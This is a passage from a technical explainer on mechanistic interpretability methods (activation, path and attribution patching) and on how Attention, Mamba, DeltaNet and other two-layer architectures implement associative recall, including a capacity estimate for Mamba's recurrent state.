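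Logit differences are still preferred. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a ten-step checklist for reviewing patching experiments, with logit difference as the example of a suitable metric, in contrast to raw probability. Under the checklist, reviewers also establish both baselines before patching and repeat the analysis with other metrics and corruptions. The choice of metric hardly matters for the Mamba result above, because recovery is either nearly complete or nearly absent, but it matters much more when many heads each contribute a little.

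### Patches that wreck the output

Heimersheim and Nanda had already noted that logit difference can improve even when a patch restores no recall. A corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that simply damages the model lowers that probability, which shifts the difference toward the correct answer.

If a patch ruins the model's output, both candidate answers may end up with tiny probabilities, and which of them is larger means little. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) includes a check for this. They patched models that were following rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted a patch as flipping the answer from one label to the other only if the two labels together kept a probability of at least 0.30. They fixed this threshold before running the main experiments. With this check, overwriting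 the activation with a random vector of matching size produced flips in only about 2% of cases.

A recall experiment could apply the same rule to the listed values. Suppose a patched run gives 3 a probability of 0.02 and 9 a probability of 0.01, and spreads the rest over tokens that are not in the list. The logit difference favours 3, but the model is no longer doing the task. The rule matters less when the metric is restored likelihood, because a probability of 0.02 would not count as a recovery. When the patch goes in the opposite direction, likelihood can mislead too, because 3 gets a low probability whether the patch has broken the whole model or removed only one link. Checking where the rest of the probability went can distinguish the two cases, since a model that has lost only the link should still choose among the listed values.

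### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of its site. If the experimenter restores the output of a layer 0 head at the value token, the change may reach the layer 1 head through its key vector or its value vector, and may also affect other components. *Path patching* limits the change to one route between a sender and a receiver.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique for attention heads. It works by corrupting an intact run:

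1. Run both inputs and store the activations.
2. Run the original input again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original values, and save what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original input a last time, with only the receiver set to that saved value, and measure the change in logit difference.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through them. For recall by induction, the sender would be the layer 0 head that attends to the previous token, and the receiver the key vector of the layer 1 head. Patching this path should make the model answer incorrectly, but it should still answer correctly when the receiver is the value vector instead.

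Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes and used it to test the textbook account of induction. Their model, trained on web text, had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. One layer 0 head attended to the previous token, and two layer 1 heads were induction heads. According to the textbook account, the induction heads take their query and value vectors directly from the tokens and their key vectors from the previous-token head. The researchers left those routes intact, gave every other route into the induction heads input from an unrelated text, and measured how much the model's loss on each token changed. On their scale, 100% means no change and 0% means the account does no better than assuming that the induction heads are irrelevant.

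The textbook account scored 28.2%. Much of the shortfall came from layer 0 heads that attend to their own position and output a transformed copy of its token, which the induction heads also read. Adding those routes to the account, while limiting the previous-token head to reading nearby tokens, raised the score to 48.6%. The textbook mechanism was therefore present, but it made up a minority of what these heads did on natural text. Agreement could be closer on the synthetic list, which has far fewer other patterns for a head to use.

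A full path patching analysis works backwards from the output, which is the first receiver. It finds the heads that affect the output, makes those the new receivers and repeats. The number of runs grows quickly, so Andersen and colleagues first discarded heads that they had scored as unimportant using a method that needs less compute. This removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the compute needed for the search by between 59.63% and 93.27%. The resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from the full search.

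### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per site. A two-layer model reading 66 tokens has 132 layer inputs, so a complete sweep takes 134 passes, including the two baseline runs. That is trivial for a small network, but large models need far more passes. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a 1,024-token prompt.

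*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects together. Let *M* be the score, such as the log probability of 3, and *a* the activation at one site. The estimated effect of restoring that site is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \big(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \nabla_a M ,$$

where the gradient ∇*M*, taken in the corrupted run, gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in *a*. The method multiplies the size of the change by the slope at its starting point. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, supplies the slope for every site. The total cost is two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sites there are.

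The linear estimate fails where the response is strongly nonlinear, as it is for attention in a recall model. Suppose the query token gives the correct position an attention weight of 0.99, and corrupting the key vector there lowers the match score by 10. With the other scores fixed, the weight *w* follows a logistic curve with slope *w*(1 − *w*), here about 0.01. The linear estimate is a fall of 0.10, but the weight actually falls from 0.99 to 0.004. Estimating from the corrupted end gives a rise of only about 0.04, because the curve is nearly flat there too. A head that performs recall perfectly can therefore appear almost irrelevant.

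Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for what follows, which takes less compute than two further forward passes. They also found that the estimate can be much too small when a component's direct effect on the answer nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either effect is then large relative to the total. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Finally, they run actual patches on the top-ranked sites. This removes false positives but may miss sites that the estimate ranked too low.

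Later work traced most of the remaining error to a different place. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that it depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the change, and hardly at all on the curvature at the patched component. They add the next term of the expansion,

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \big(\nabla_a^2 M\big)\, \delta ,$$

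with δ for the change in the activation. This takes one more backward pass per site. The size of the new term relative to the linear estimate also serves as a warning sign for sites that need an exact patch. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect 4.4 times. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction's benefit varies widely between tasks. The error reported here is the average over the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 19.8% to 8.4% on indirect object identification, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on factual recall. For a small Pythia model on indirect object identification, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps brought it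 down to 18.0%.

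## Seven architectures compared on the same recall task

Exact patching takes little compute in a two-layer model, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues could use it routinely. They trained seven architectures on the same recall task, measured each one's accuracy, and then restored single activations at the input to layer 1. The successful models can be ranked by accuracy, but patching also separates them into two groups, with Attention and Based in one and Mamba and DeltaNet in the other.

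### The models and their training

All the models have two layers and start from random weights. They differ mainly in the component that moves information between tokens.

| Architecture | How information moves between tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention | One attention head per layer, with position embeddings |
| Based | A convolution of width 3 in layer 0, linear attention in layer 1 |
| BaseConv | A convolution of width 3 in layer 0, a convolution as long as the whole input in layer 1 |
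| Hyena | Long convolutions whose outputs are multiplied with other copies of the input |
| H3 | State space steps combined by multiplication |
| Mamba | A convolution of width 4 followed by a selective state update, in both layers |
| DeltaNet | A matrix memory that corrects itself as it writes |

DeltaNet is a refinement of the matrix memory *S* that adds up products of value and key vectors. Before it writes a new pair, it checks what the memory already returns for that key, and it stores only the difference:

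$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,\big(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i\big)\,k_i^{\top}.$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes. If β is 1 and the key vector has length 1, the memory then returns exactly *v* for that key, whatever it returned before. The third version of the paper, which Arora, Rathi and colleagues posted in January 2026, includes DeltaNet. An earlier version covered only the other six architectures.

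Each model trained on 100,032 of the 32-pair lists described earlier, going through them 16 times in batches of 32, for about 50,000 weight updates. The training loss covered only the answer to the query. The researchers trained every architecture at widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. For each width they tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and kept the model with the highest accuracy. Using a single learning rate could have favoured whichever architecture it suited. The reported numbers are for the best model found, not averages over repeated runs.

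### Recovery in the widest models

As described earlier, the intervention replaces the listed key that matches the query, then restores the original vector at one token. These are the likelihoods, in percent, for the four architectures that learned the task well at width 256.

| Architecture | Original | Corrupted | Key token restored | Value token restored | Query token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
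| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the Attention row, replacing one key takes the model from near certainty to 4.8%. Restoring the value token's vector brings the whole likelihood back, and restoring either of the other two tokens changes it by only half a point. As restored fractions, the value and query columns are

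$$\frac{100.0-4.8}{100.0-4.8} = 1, \qquad \frac{4.3-4.8}{100.0-4.8} \approx -0.005 .$$

Recovery at the value token alone is the mark of induction.

Based shows the same pattern, largely because of its design. Layer 0 contains only a convolution of width 3, so in the list A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C it can carry the first C only to the next two tokens, 3 and F. Retrieval therefore can't happen before layer 1. Patching shows that layer 1 relies on the copy of C at the 3, since restoring that one vector gives full recovery without the copy at the F.

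Mamba recovers fully at the query token and hardly at all at the value token. DeltaNet does the same, with restored fractions at the query and value tokens of

$$\frac{84.7-1.3}{84.8-1.3} \approx 0.999, \qquad \frac{0.5-1.3}{84.8-1.3} \approx -0.010 .$$

Both models therefore use direct retrieval in layer 0. In Mamba, further experiments inside the layer show that the short convolution joins the 3 and the C.

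The small differences in the table deserve little weight, and the main result doesn't depend on them. In Based, restoring the query token should have no effect, because the convolution in layer 0 cannot reach from the query back to a listed key. The reported likelihood still moves from 7.4% to 7.1%, perhaps because the two measurements used different replacement keys, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are evidently within the noise. The corrupted likelihoods are also uncertain. If a model put all its probability on one randomly chosen listed value, its average likelihood over 320 lists would be about 3%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. DeltaNet's 1.3% and Attention's 4.8% are both within two standard errors of that.

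Most other Attention training runs show the same pattern as the best model. In the earlier version of the paper, Arora, Rathi and colleagues computed restored fractions for every run in the sweep that showed some recall, and nearly all the Attention runs recovered completely at the value token.

Whether a model performs induction seems to depend more on how its components are distributed over the layers than on whether it has a fixed-size state. Based performs induction even though its linear attention has a fixed-size state. Its local filter is in one layer and its long-range component is in the next, so the joined pair has to cross the boundary where the experimenters patch. Mamba has both components in every layer and can complete both steps before that boundary.

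Mamba's likelihood in the table is 5.5 points higher than DeltaNet's, but this doesn't show that Mamba has a better memory. A difference of a few points between two complete architectures could come from any of the parts that differ, or from training. Boesch and Wee object to such comparisons because several things change together: the short convolution, the rule for updating the state and the rate at which old content decays. They isolated the update rule in a small recurrent model by turning on and off the term that erases a key's old content, which is the idea behind DeltaNet. With 32 pairs and no convolution, accuracy was 0.653 with the erasing term and 0.390 without it. Adding a convolution to both variants raised these scores to 0.992 and 0.958.

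### The layer that does the work can change

The pattern is clear at width 256, where Mamba always retrieves in layer 0. At width 32, the best Mamba model has a likelihood of 74.4%. The *key* token is the one that matters there, since restoring it gives a likelihood of 70.9%. The restored fraction is about 0.95 for any corrupted likelihood below 10%.

The narrow model therefore uses direct retrieval like the wide one, but in layer 1. Attention shows no such change. At width 32 it already solves the task perfectly, and restoring the value token recovers 100%.

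Patching only the value and query tokens would have produced no recovery in the narrow Mamba, and an experimenter might have concluded that it used some unknown mechanism. The experiment therefore has to patch the key token too, even though doing so has no effect in the wide models.

To see directly which layer writes the answer at the query token, Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained models with one, two and three layers and restored the output of each layer's sequence component (the attention, convolution or state update) at that token. Among the models that performed well, Mamba and Hyena mostly wrote the answer in layer 0, however many layers they had. Some Mamba models used the last layer instead, but no three-layer Mamba model used the middle one. Attention, Based and BaseConv mostly wrote the answer in layer 1, as expected if layer 0 joins the pairs. In a few three-layer Attention and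 Based models, layer 2 also contributed.

Adding a third layer barely improved accuracy. Mamba at width 32 did much worse with three layers, which the researchers suspect was a training failure. Direct retrieval needs only one layer, so a deeper model could perform it in any of several layers, and a single trained model is weak evidence of which layer an architecture favours.

### Why failed models reveal no mechanism

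H3 and BaseConv did not learn the 32-pair task, so their restored fractions on it are as meaningless as that of the 128-wide H3 model discussed earlier. The fraction's denominator is the difference between the original and corrupted likelihoods. In that H3 model the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, so a shift of 0.1 points in the patched run changes the fraction by an eighth. In the 256-wide Attention model, the same shift changes it by about a thousandth. Also, if a model never retrieves the value, the patch has no retrieval to locate, and any small effect of the corruption may come from something else, such as a tendency to predict values near the end of the list.

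Arora, Rathi and colleagues limited their analysis across training runs to those in which the corruption lowered the likelihood by more than one percentage point. The 128-wide H3 model would not pass, and only one BaseConv run did. That run recovered mostly at the value token, which hints at induction, but a single run that barely qualified is weak evidence. The threshold is also lenient, since the fraction can still be very noisy when the drop is only one point.

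Hyena lies in between, with its best two-layer model at width 256 answering correctly on 29.69% of lists (95 out of 320). That is far from solving the task but far above the 3% expected from guessing among the listed values, so the model does some recall. In the best Hyena models, recovery occurred almost entirely at the query token. In weaker runs of Hyena and the other state space models, it occurred partly at the query and partly at the key, as if both layers did some of the retrieval.

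BaseConv's failure likely comes from its retrieval step. Its layer 0 has the same design as Based's, and both can join a value to the key before it. They differ only in layer 1, where Based compares the query with the stored keys, while BaseConv applies a long filter whose weights depend on distance and not on content. BaseConv also multiplies its signals together, which gives it some dependence on content, but a key can occur at 32 different distances from the query. Testing this explanation would require a BaseConv model that had learned at least part of the task.

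These failures also do not prove that an architecture cannot do recall. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state space layers combined with feed-forward layers can solve this same task, in which one query follows a list of distinct keys. The number of parameters required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

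Boesch and Wee show how wide that gap can be. Their small recurrent models could recall from 32 pairs but fell to chance when they had to retrieve one of only four pairs across a stretch of distractor tokens. Training that began with short distances and gradually lengthened them raised the same architecture's accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000. This method succeeded on 7 of 10 random seeds, whereas denser supervision without the gradual lengthening succeeded on 1. A researcher who had trained a single model with only the denser supervision would probably have reported that the architecture could not do the task.

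### A check with one-layer models

One-layer models offer a test of the patching results that requires no patching. If Mamba's layer 0 does the entire recall, a Mamba with only that layer should do about as well. If Attention needs layer 0 to join each pair and layer 1 to retrieve, a one-layer Attention model should fail.

Both predictions held when Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained one-layer models on the same lists. Attention failed to learn the task. Mamba at width 256 reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the best two-layer model, a difference of 16 lists out of 320. Hyena scored 31.56% with one layer and 29.69% with two, a difference of six lists that could easily be chance.

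Mamba could still perform recall without its second layer, which is the result that matters for the mechanism. Its gain after the layer was removed is not evidence that a second layer does harm, because each figure comes from the best run of a sweep and another round of training could shrink or reverse the difference.

One-layer Based also failed, but that result adds no information because, with one layer, Based and BaseConv are the same model, a single convolution of width 3. At the query token, this filter covers only the query, the divider before it and the last value in the list, so it cannot learn to look up any of the other 31 pairs. Attention's failure is more informative because a single attention head can reach every token in the list.

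The one-layer Mamba's success shows that one layer *can* do the whole task, but the two-layer model has different weights and may work differently. The patches show where the two-layer model has the answer but give little evidence about what would happen without layer 1, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

### Associative Treecall

Every listed value comes right after its key, which the fixed-width filters in several of the architectures can exploit. To test whether the mechanisms depend on adjacency, Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed *Associative Treecall*, a recall task in which a grammar determines which tokens belong together.

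A grammar here is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. Take three rules, in which only the capital letters can be rewritten:

X → Y d Z a

Y → f c

Z → g h b

Starting from X, they produce the string f c d g h b a. The last symbol of every rule is an ordinary token, and it is the *parent* of the other symbols in that rule. Where one of those symbols has itself been rewritten, its own last token stands in for it. So c is the parent of f, b is the parent of g and h, and a is the parent of c, d and b. The query names a child, and the model must give its parent:

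f c d g h b a, query c → a

The child corresponds to the key in the recall task, and the parent to the value. The answer comes one token after f but five tokens after c, so a model can no longer find it by counting a fixed number of places from the key. The design imitates phrases in natural language, in which one word, the head, determines what kind of phrase it is.

In the main experiment, the grammar has 40 symbols that can be rewritten, with at most five rules for each and at most five symbols per rule. Its 20 ordinary tokens serve as both keys and values. Because tokens can repeat within a string, a query always refers to the last occurrence. The sampling gives each child less weight the more siblings it has, so that rules with many children don't supply most of the questions. The models trained for 32 passes through the data, twice as many as on the lists.

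All strings come from the same grammar, in which some parents are more likely than others for a given child, so a model can learn typical pairings during training and guess. The likelihood of the correct answer therefore stays well above zero after the key is corrupted, which leaves a smaller gap for the patches to restore than on the random lists. A high original score is also weaker evidence of recall.

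Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. This surprised the researchers, because Mamba's short fixed filter should have trouble with variable distances. At width 256, Based scored 92.2%, and BaseConv, which had failed on the lists, scored 89.7%. A task with twenty tokens and a partly predictable grammar is evidently easier than one with 8,192 tokens paired at random.

An earlier version of the paper also tested longer rules, with up to ten symbols each, which put parents and children further apart. On these, Mamba reached 92.19% accuracy at width 256 and Attention reached 80.94%. Attention was slightly more accurate only with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and widths up to 64.

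The mechanisms largely carried over from the lists, though with more variation between models:

| Architecture | 32-pair lists | Associative Treecall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Induction | Mainly induction |
| Based | Induction | Mainly induction |
| BaseConv | Not learned | Mainly induction |
| Mamba | Direct retrieval | Direct retrieval |
| DeltaNet | Direct retrieval | Direct retrieval |
| Hyena | Partial recall, mostly direct retrieval | Direct retrieval |
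| H3 | Not learned | Direct retrieval |

Attention, Based and BaseConv recovered mainly when the researchers restored the parent, which serves as the value token in this task. The other architectures recovered when the researchers restored the key or the query, depending on which layer did the retrieval. Mamba's entry applies to the standard design, which includes a convolution. Without the convolution, Mamba uses a different mechanism on this task.

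BaseConv is the most useful addition. It rarely succeeded on the lists, and the one run that passed the filter pointed to induction. On Treecall it performs well enough for the patches to be informative, and they also suggest induction. This fits its layout, which matches that of Based in layer 0.

That layout also means that "induction" can describe only part of what Based and BaseConv do here. A filter of width 3 can bring a child to its parent only if the parent is at most two tokens away. In the example, it could join f to c and g to b, but not c to a. Based and BaseConv need another mechanism for the more distant pairs, and part of their score probably comes from learned regularities of the grammar. Attention doesn't have this limit because its layer 0 can reach any earlier token.

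The one-layer comparison is less clear-cut on this task for the same reason. At width 256, attention's accuracy fell from 96.25% with two layers to 74.69% with one, placing it among the worst architectures, alongside Based and BaseConv. But it still got most answers right. Knowing which parents are common seems to be enough to answer many of the queries, and every architecture lost accuracy on pairings withheld from training.

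Attention did very poorly on the lists without position embeddings, but on Treecall the smaller Attention models did better without them than with them. This is another sign that Treecall depends less on exact position.

Small changes to the question can make the task useless for comparing models. Arora, Rathi and colleagues also tried asking for a token's rightmost sibling instead of its parent. In the example, the rightmost sibling of g is h, and h counts as its own rightmost sibling. Every architecture scored above 80% at every width, except the one-layer Based and BaseConv models. The researchers suspect that this version is too easy because the grammar's rules often fix the siblings in advance and the answer is sometimes the query token itself.

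## How Mamba recalls within a single layer

In a wide Mamba, the query token's vector already contains the answer after layer 0. Arora, Rathi and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from this in the first version of their paper, posted in May 2025. According to its abstract, state space models other than Based compute the associations between keys and values "only at the last state", meaning at the query token. Such a model would read the list A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 without linking the 3 to the C, and would link them only when C appeared again as the query.

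In the third version, from January 2026, Arora, Rathi and colleagues change their conclusion after patching activations inside layer 0. They find that Mamba joins values to keys while it is still processing the list.

### A patch inside layer 0

A Mamba layer first applies a short convolution and then uses the output vector to update its recurrent state. The finer experiment patches that vector. As before, H replaces the listed C, but the experimenter now restores the convolution's original output at a single token.

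A filter of width 4 mixes each token with the three before it, so replacing the C changes the filter's output at four positions:

| Position | Token | Tokens mixed into the filter's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C, 2, A |
| 4 | 3 | 3, C, 2, A |
| 5 | F | F, 3, C, 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 9, F, 3, C |

The model cannot link the pair at the C because the value has not yet appeared. Both tokens have appeared by each of the other three positions. In nine trained models, Arora, Rathi and colleagues found the information about the key at the *next key token*, which in this list is the F.

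The convolution has separate weights for each number in the vector, so it can keep the C and the 3 apart at that position. Some numbers can carry the C from two places back, and others the 3 from one place back. The state update then receives both the key and the value and can store them as a pair. In principle the model could also join them at the 3, where the key is one place back and the value is the current token.

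The researchers count this as induction because information about the key moves to a later token in the list, and the query token gets its answer from what the layer stored there. An attention model holds the joined pair in the residual stream between two layers, whereas Mamba passes it straight from the convolution into the recurrent state of the same layer. "Direct retrieval" still describes what crosses the layer boundary, but not what happens inside the layer.

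Patching the layer 1 input can't show this because the patch is applied after layer 0 has run. In the corrupted run, layer 0 stores the 3 with H instead of C, finds no match for the query and writes no answer at the query token. Restoring the layer 1 input at the 3 or the F could recover the answer only if layer 1 searched the list again, and in these models it does not. Patching the layer 0 input can't show it either, because no information has moved between tokens yet and only the C's own vector contains the C.

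Between these two boundaries, the information moves from the C to the F and then from the F to the query token. The recurrent state carries it from the F to the query token. This state passes from token to token inside the layer, and the residual stream receives only what the layer reads out of the state at each position.

The early version of the paper listed this gap among its limitations. It also reported that Mamba failed to learn the task without its filter of width 4, which fits poorly with pairing at the query token. At that position, the filter reaches only the query, the divider and the last listed pair, so removing it should do little harm to a model that matches all 32 keys with their values there.

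### Retraining with shorter filters

That result came from an ablation before training. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained new Mamba models on the 32-pair lists with filters of width 4, 3, 2 and 1, and with no filter. Accuracy jumped when the width increased from 1 to 2. A filter of width 1 is still present in the model, but it only rescales each token's own vector and can't access the previous token. The models evidently needed that access.

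With a filter of width 2, a single layer can join a value to its key only at the value token, because the filter can carry the C only as far as the 3. In the width-4 models, the join happens at the next key. Wider filters also made models more likely to complete the retrieval in layer 0 instead of layer 1.

Based depends on its short filter too. Replacing it with a convolution as long as the input made recall much worse. But a short filter does not guarantee recall, since Hyena has one and still answers fewer than a third of the lists correctly.

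Adding a filter can also let an architecture that otherwise needs two layers perform recall in one. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) raised a one-layer attention model from 2% to 99% on multi-query recall by adding a convolution before its query, key and value vectors. Adding it to the key vectors alone worked equally well, while adding it to the query vectors alone left accuracy at 2%. The induction account predicts both results. A filter on the value vectors alone also gave 99%, which is harder to explain, because if the filter looks only backwards, the value vector at the listed C would contain no information about the 3.

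### A different mechanism on Associative Treecall

The convolution matters less on Associative Treecall, the grammar-based task in which the answer can be several tokens away from the token in the question. Mamba without the convolution still reached 93.4% accuracy at width 256. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues patched these models, they found induction across two layers, as in an attention model. Layer 0 moves information about the child to the parent token, and layer 1 retrieves the parent from there.

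Removing the convolution before training therefore changed the mechanism, but the model still performs well. An experimenter who compared only accuracies would conclude that the convolution hardly matters on this task, and one who patched only the standard Mamba might conclude that Mamba cannot do two-layer induction.

The same architecture failed on the plain lists, which is puzzling. If layer 0 can carry a child across several tokens to its parent without a filter, it should be able to carry a key across one token to its value. The plain lists may be harder to learn, since Treecall's partly predictable grammar lets a model improve gradually before it learns to retrieve anything. Some of the 93.4% may also come from learning the grammar rather than from retrieval.

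### The dispute over learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto got a one-layer Mamba to recall from plain lists without the convolution. It scored 98% on multi-query recall, compared with 99% with the convolution. It also scored 98% when they removed the gating, which multiplies the layer's output by a second signal computed from the input.

Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute much of the reported weakness of recurrent models to poorly chosen learning rates. Across more than 3,000 training runs, two-layer attention models did well over a wide range of rates. Mamba's recall stayed near zero at most rates and came close to perfect only within a narrow window, which the rates used in *Zoology* could miss. DeltaNet was about as robust as attention. They suspect Mamba's decay causes this sensitivity, because the layer shrinks its old state at every token and the training signal from early tokens fades.

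The range of learning rates that works well is narrow. Boesch and Wee trained the official version of Mamba-2 on 32 pairs at three learning rates. It scored 0.867 at a rate of 0.001 and 0.955 at 0.003, but only 0.606 at 0.01, where two of the five runs collapsed.

Their tests of the convolution, mentioned earlier, also show how much of its gain survives tuning. These are accuracies on 32 pairs for small one-layer models:

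| Model and learning rate | Without the convolution | With the convolution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, same rate for both | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet, both tuned | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2, same rate for both | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2, only the version without the convolution tuned | 0.172 | 0.592 | 0.42 |

Tuning removes most of the convolution's advantage in Gated DeltaNet but almost none of it in Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 result is less certain than it looks, because Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates without the convolution, the highest ten times the lowest. They could have missed a narrow window of better rates between or outside those three. But they did not tune the version with the convolution in this comparison, so the gain at the best rates could also be larger than 0.42.

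Their task may also make the filter seem more important than it is. The model fills in a masked token right after each queried key, so the filter can carry the key forward one token to where the model answers, as well as joining the pairs in the list. On the lists of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, the model answers at the query token itself, so the filter doesn't have to move the key. The models in this unreviewed preprint are also tiny, with about 29,000 parameters.

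Differences in training probably explain part of the conflict between the other two studies. Okpekpe and Orvieto's models went through 100,000 sequences 50 times and answered at least four queries in each, for at least 20 million scored answers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues scored one answer per list, or about 1.6 million in all. They searched over learning rates, so they did not just pick a bad one, but a Mamba without a filter may need more training than their models had.

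It is less obvious how a single Mamba layer could link a value to its key without a filter. At the 3, the layer adds information to its state that depends only on the 3. But it also shrinks the old state, where the C is the newest item, by a factor that depends on the 3. Scaling the stored trace of C in this way could leave a usable record of the pair. Patching the state of such a model at the 3 could test this.

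The studies contradict each other less if we separate what a trained model does from what its architecture can learn. The patches inside layer 0 show that the standard Mamba models in the experiment use their convolution to join pairs. A Mamba trained without a convolution can still learn another method, as it did on Treecall and as Okpekpe and Orvieto report for lists. Their 98% result is strong evidence against the hypothesis in the early version of Arora, Rathi and colleagues' paper that such models *need* the convolution for recall, but not against the claim that the standard model uses it.

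The convolution may still make recall much easier to learn. In a harder task, Boesch and Wee separated the list from the query with distractor pairs that reused the listed keys. Under one training recipe, a two-layer recurrent model learned this task in 9 of 10 runs with the convolution and in none of 10 without it.

### A hash table in the recurrent state

Once the convolution has joined a pair, the layer has to store it in a small state alongside all the other pairs. Koren and colleagues explain how this works in a simplified single-layer Mamba. They removed the gating, nonlinearities, normalisation, residual connections and decay, leaving only a short convolution and the accumulating matrix memory described earlier.

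The circuit they propose works as follows on the example list:

1. The model turns each token *t* into a vector *e*(*t*) of *D* numbers and makes two copies of it.
2. A convolution of width 2 delays one copy by a token. At the 3, the result contains *e*(C) in one half and *e*(3) in the other.
3. A projection compresses the delayed half into a key vector *g*(C) of *N* numbers. The layer adds the outer product of *e*(3) and *g*(C) to its state.
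4. At the query token, the same projection turns the current token into a query vector, again *g*(C). Multiplying the state by this vector returns a mixture of the stored values in which the 3 dominates.
5. The output layer compares the mixture with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary.

For stored pairs with keys *k* and values *v*, the score of a candidate answer *u* to the query *q* is

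$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{n} \big(e(u)\cdot e(v_n)\big)\,\big(g(k_n)\cdot g(q)\big).$$

If every token had its own dimension, the pairs would not interfere. The state would be a table with a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key, with a 1 for each listed pair. For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, this table would have about a million cells. But when *D* and *N* are both 32, the part of the state that stores the values has only 1,024 numbers.

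The compression works because projections that look random keep different tokens nearly at right angles to each other. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores each item at an address computed by scrambling its key. The model's scrambling is linear and inexact, so all the pairs share the same numbers and interfere slightly.

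### Reading the state back

The compressed state looks like noise. To interpret it, Koren and colleagues project it back into vocabulary space, using the trained model's own weights. They multiply the state on one side by the map from the layer's output to token scores, and on the other side by the map from tokens to query vectors:

$$T = W_{\text{output}}\; h\; W_{\text{query}}.$$

The result is a table with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key. In a trained linear Mamba, the entries for the pairs in the input were large and the rest were close to zero. For the example list, the largest entry in the column for C would be in the row for 3.

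This picture is weaker evidence than it seems, because each column of the table is essentially a linear model's output for one possible query. Any linear model that answers correctly will produce a table like this. The weights are more informative, but an experimenter cannot compare individual matrices with the proposed circuit, because training can arrive at many versions of it. Rotating the vectors in one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes both matrices but leaves the model's behaviour the same.

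Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the matrices into two combined maps that such rotations do not affect. The first determines which stored token the query matches, and the second which stored token the model outputs. In the trained model, the query matched only the earlier token of each stored pair, and the model output only the later token. Every other connection was close to zero, as expected from the circuit.

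They also removed the convolution, and the simplified model, which had recalled almost perfectly with a filter of width 2, failed completely. This is consistent with Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98%, because the simplified model has no decay that depends on the current token, so it lacks the other way a value could affect the stored trace of its key.

### How much the state can hold

The score formula also gives an estimate of how often recall succeeds. The correct answer gets a score of about 1, and interference adds noise from two sources. The matching pair returns the vector for 3, which overlaps slightly with the vectors of other tokens and contributes a variance of 1/*D*. Each other pair contributes only if both its key and its value happen to overlap with the wrong tokens, which gives a variance of about 1/(*ND*) per pair. For *N_f* pairs the total is

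$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{D} + \frac{a N_f}{ND} = \frac{aN_f + N}{ND},$$

where *a* is 1 for a single query after the list. For multi-query recall it is about 5/4, because the state goes on accumulating products while the model processes the queries.

The correct answer has to beat the luckiest wrong token. Among *V* random scores, the largest is typically about √(2 ln *V*) standard deviations above the average. Koren and colleagues arrive at

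$$p_{\text{recall}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. They derived this formula for the simplified linear model only.

For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs, one query and *N* = 32, the second term is √(2 ln 1024) ≈ 3.72. With *D* = 32, the first term is √(1024/48) ≈ 4.62, so the predicted recall is Φ(0.90) ≈ 0.82. With *D* = 64, the first term rises to √(2048/48) ≈ 6.53, and the predicted recall is above 0.99.

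Doubling *N* instead of *D* uses the same amount of state but helps less, raising the prediction from 0.82 to 0.91. A larger *N* separates the keys better but doesn't reduce the overlap between the vectors of different values. With *D* fixed at 32, the prediction for this task never exceeds about 0.97, however large *N* becomes.

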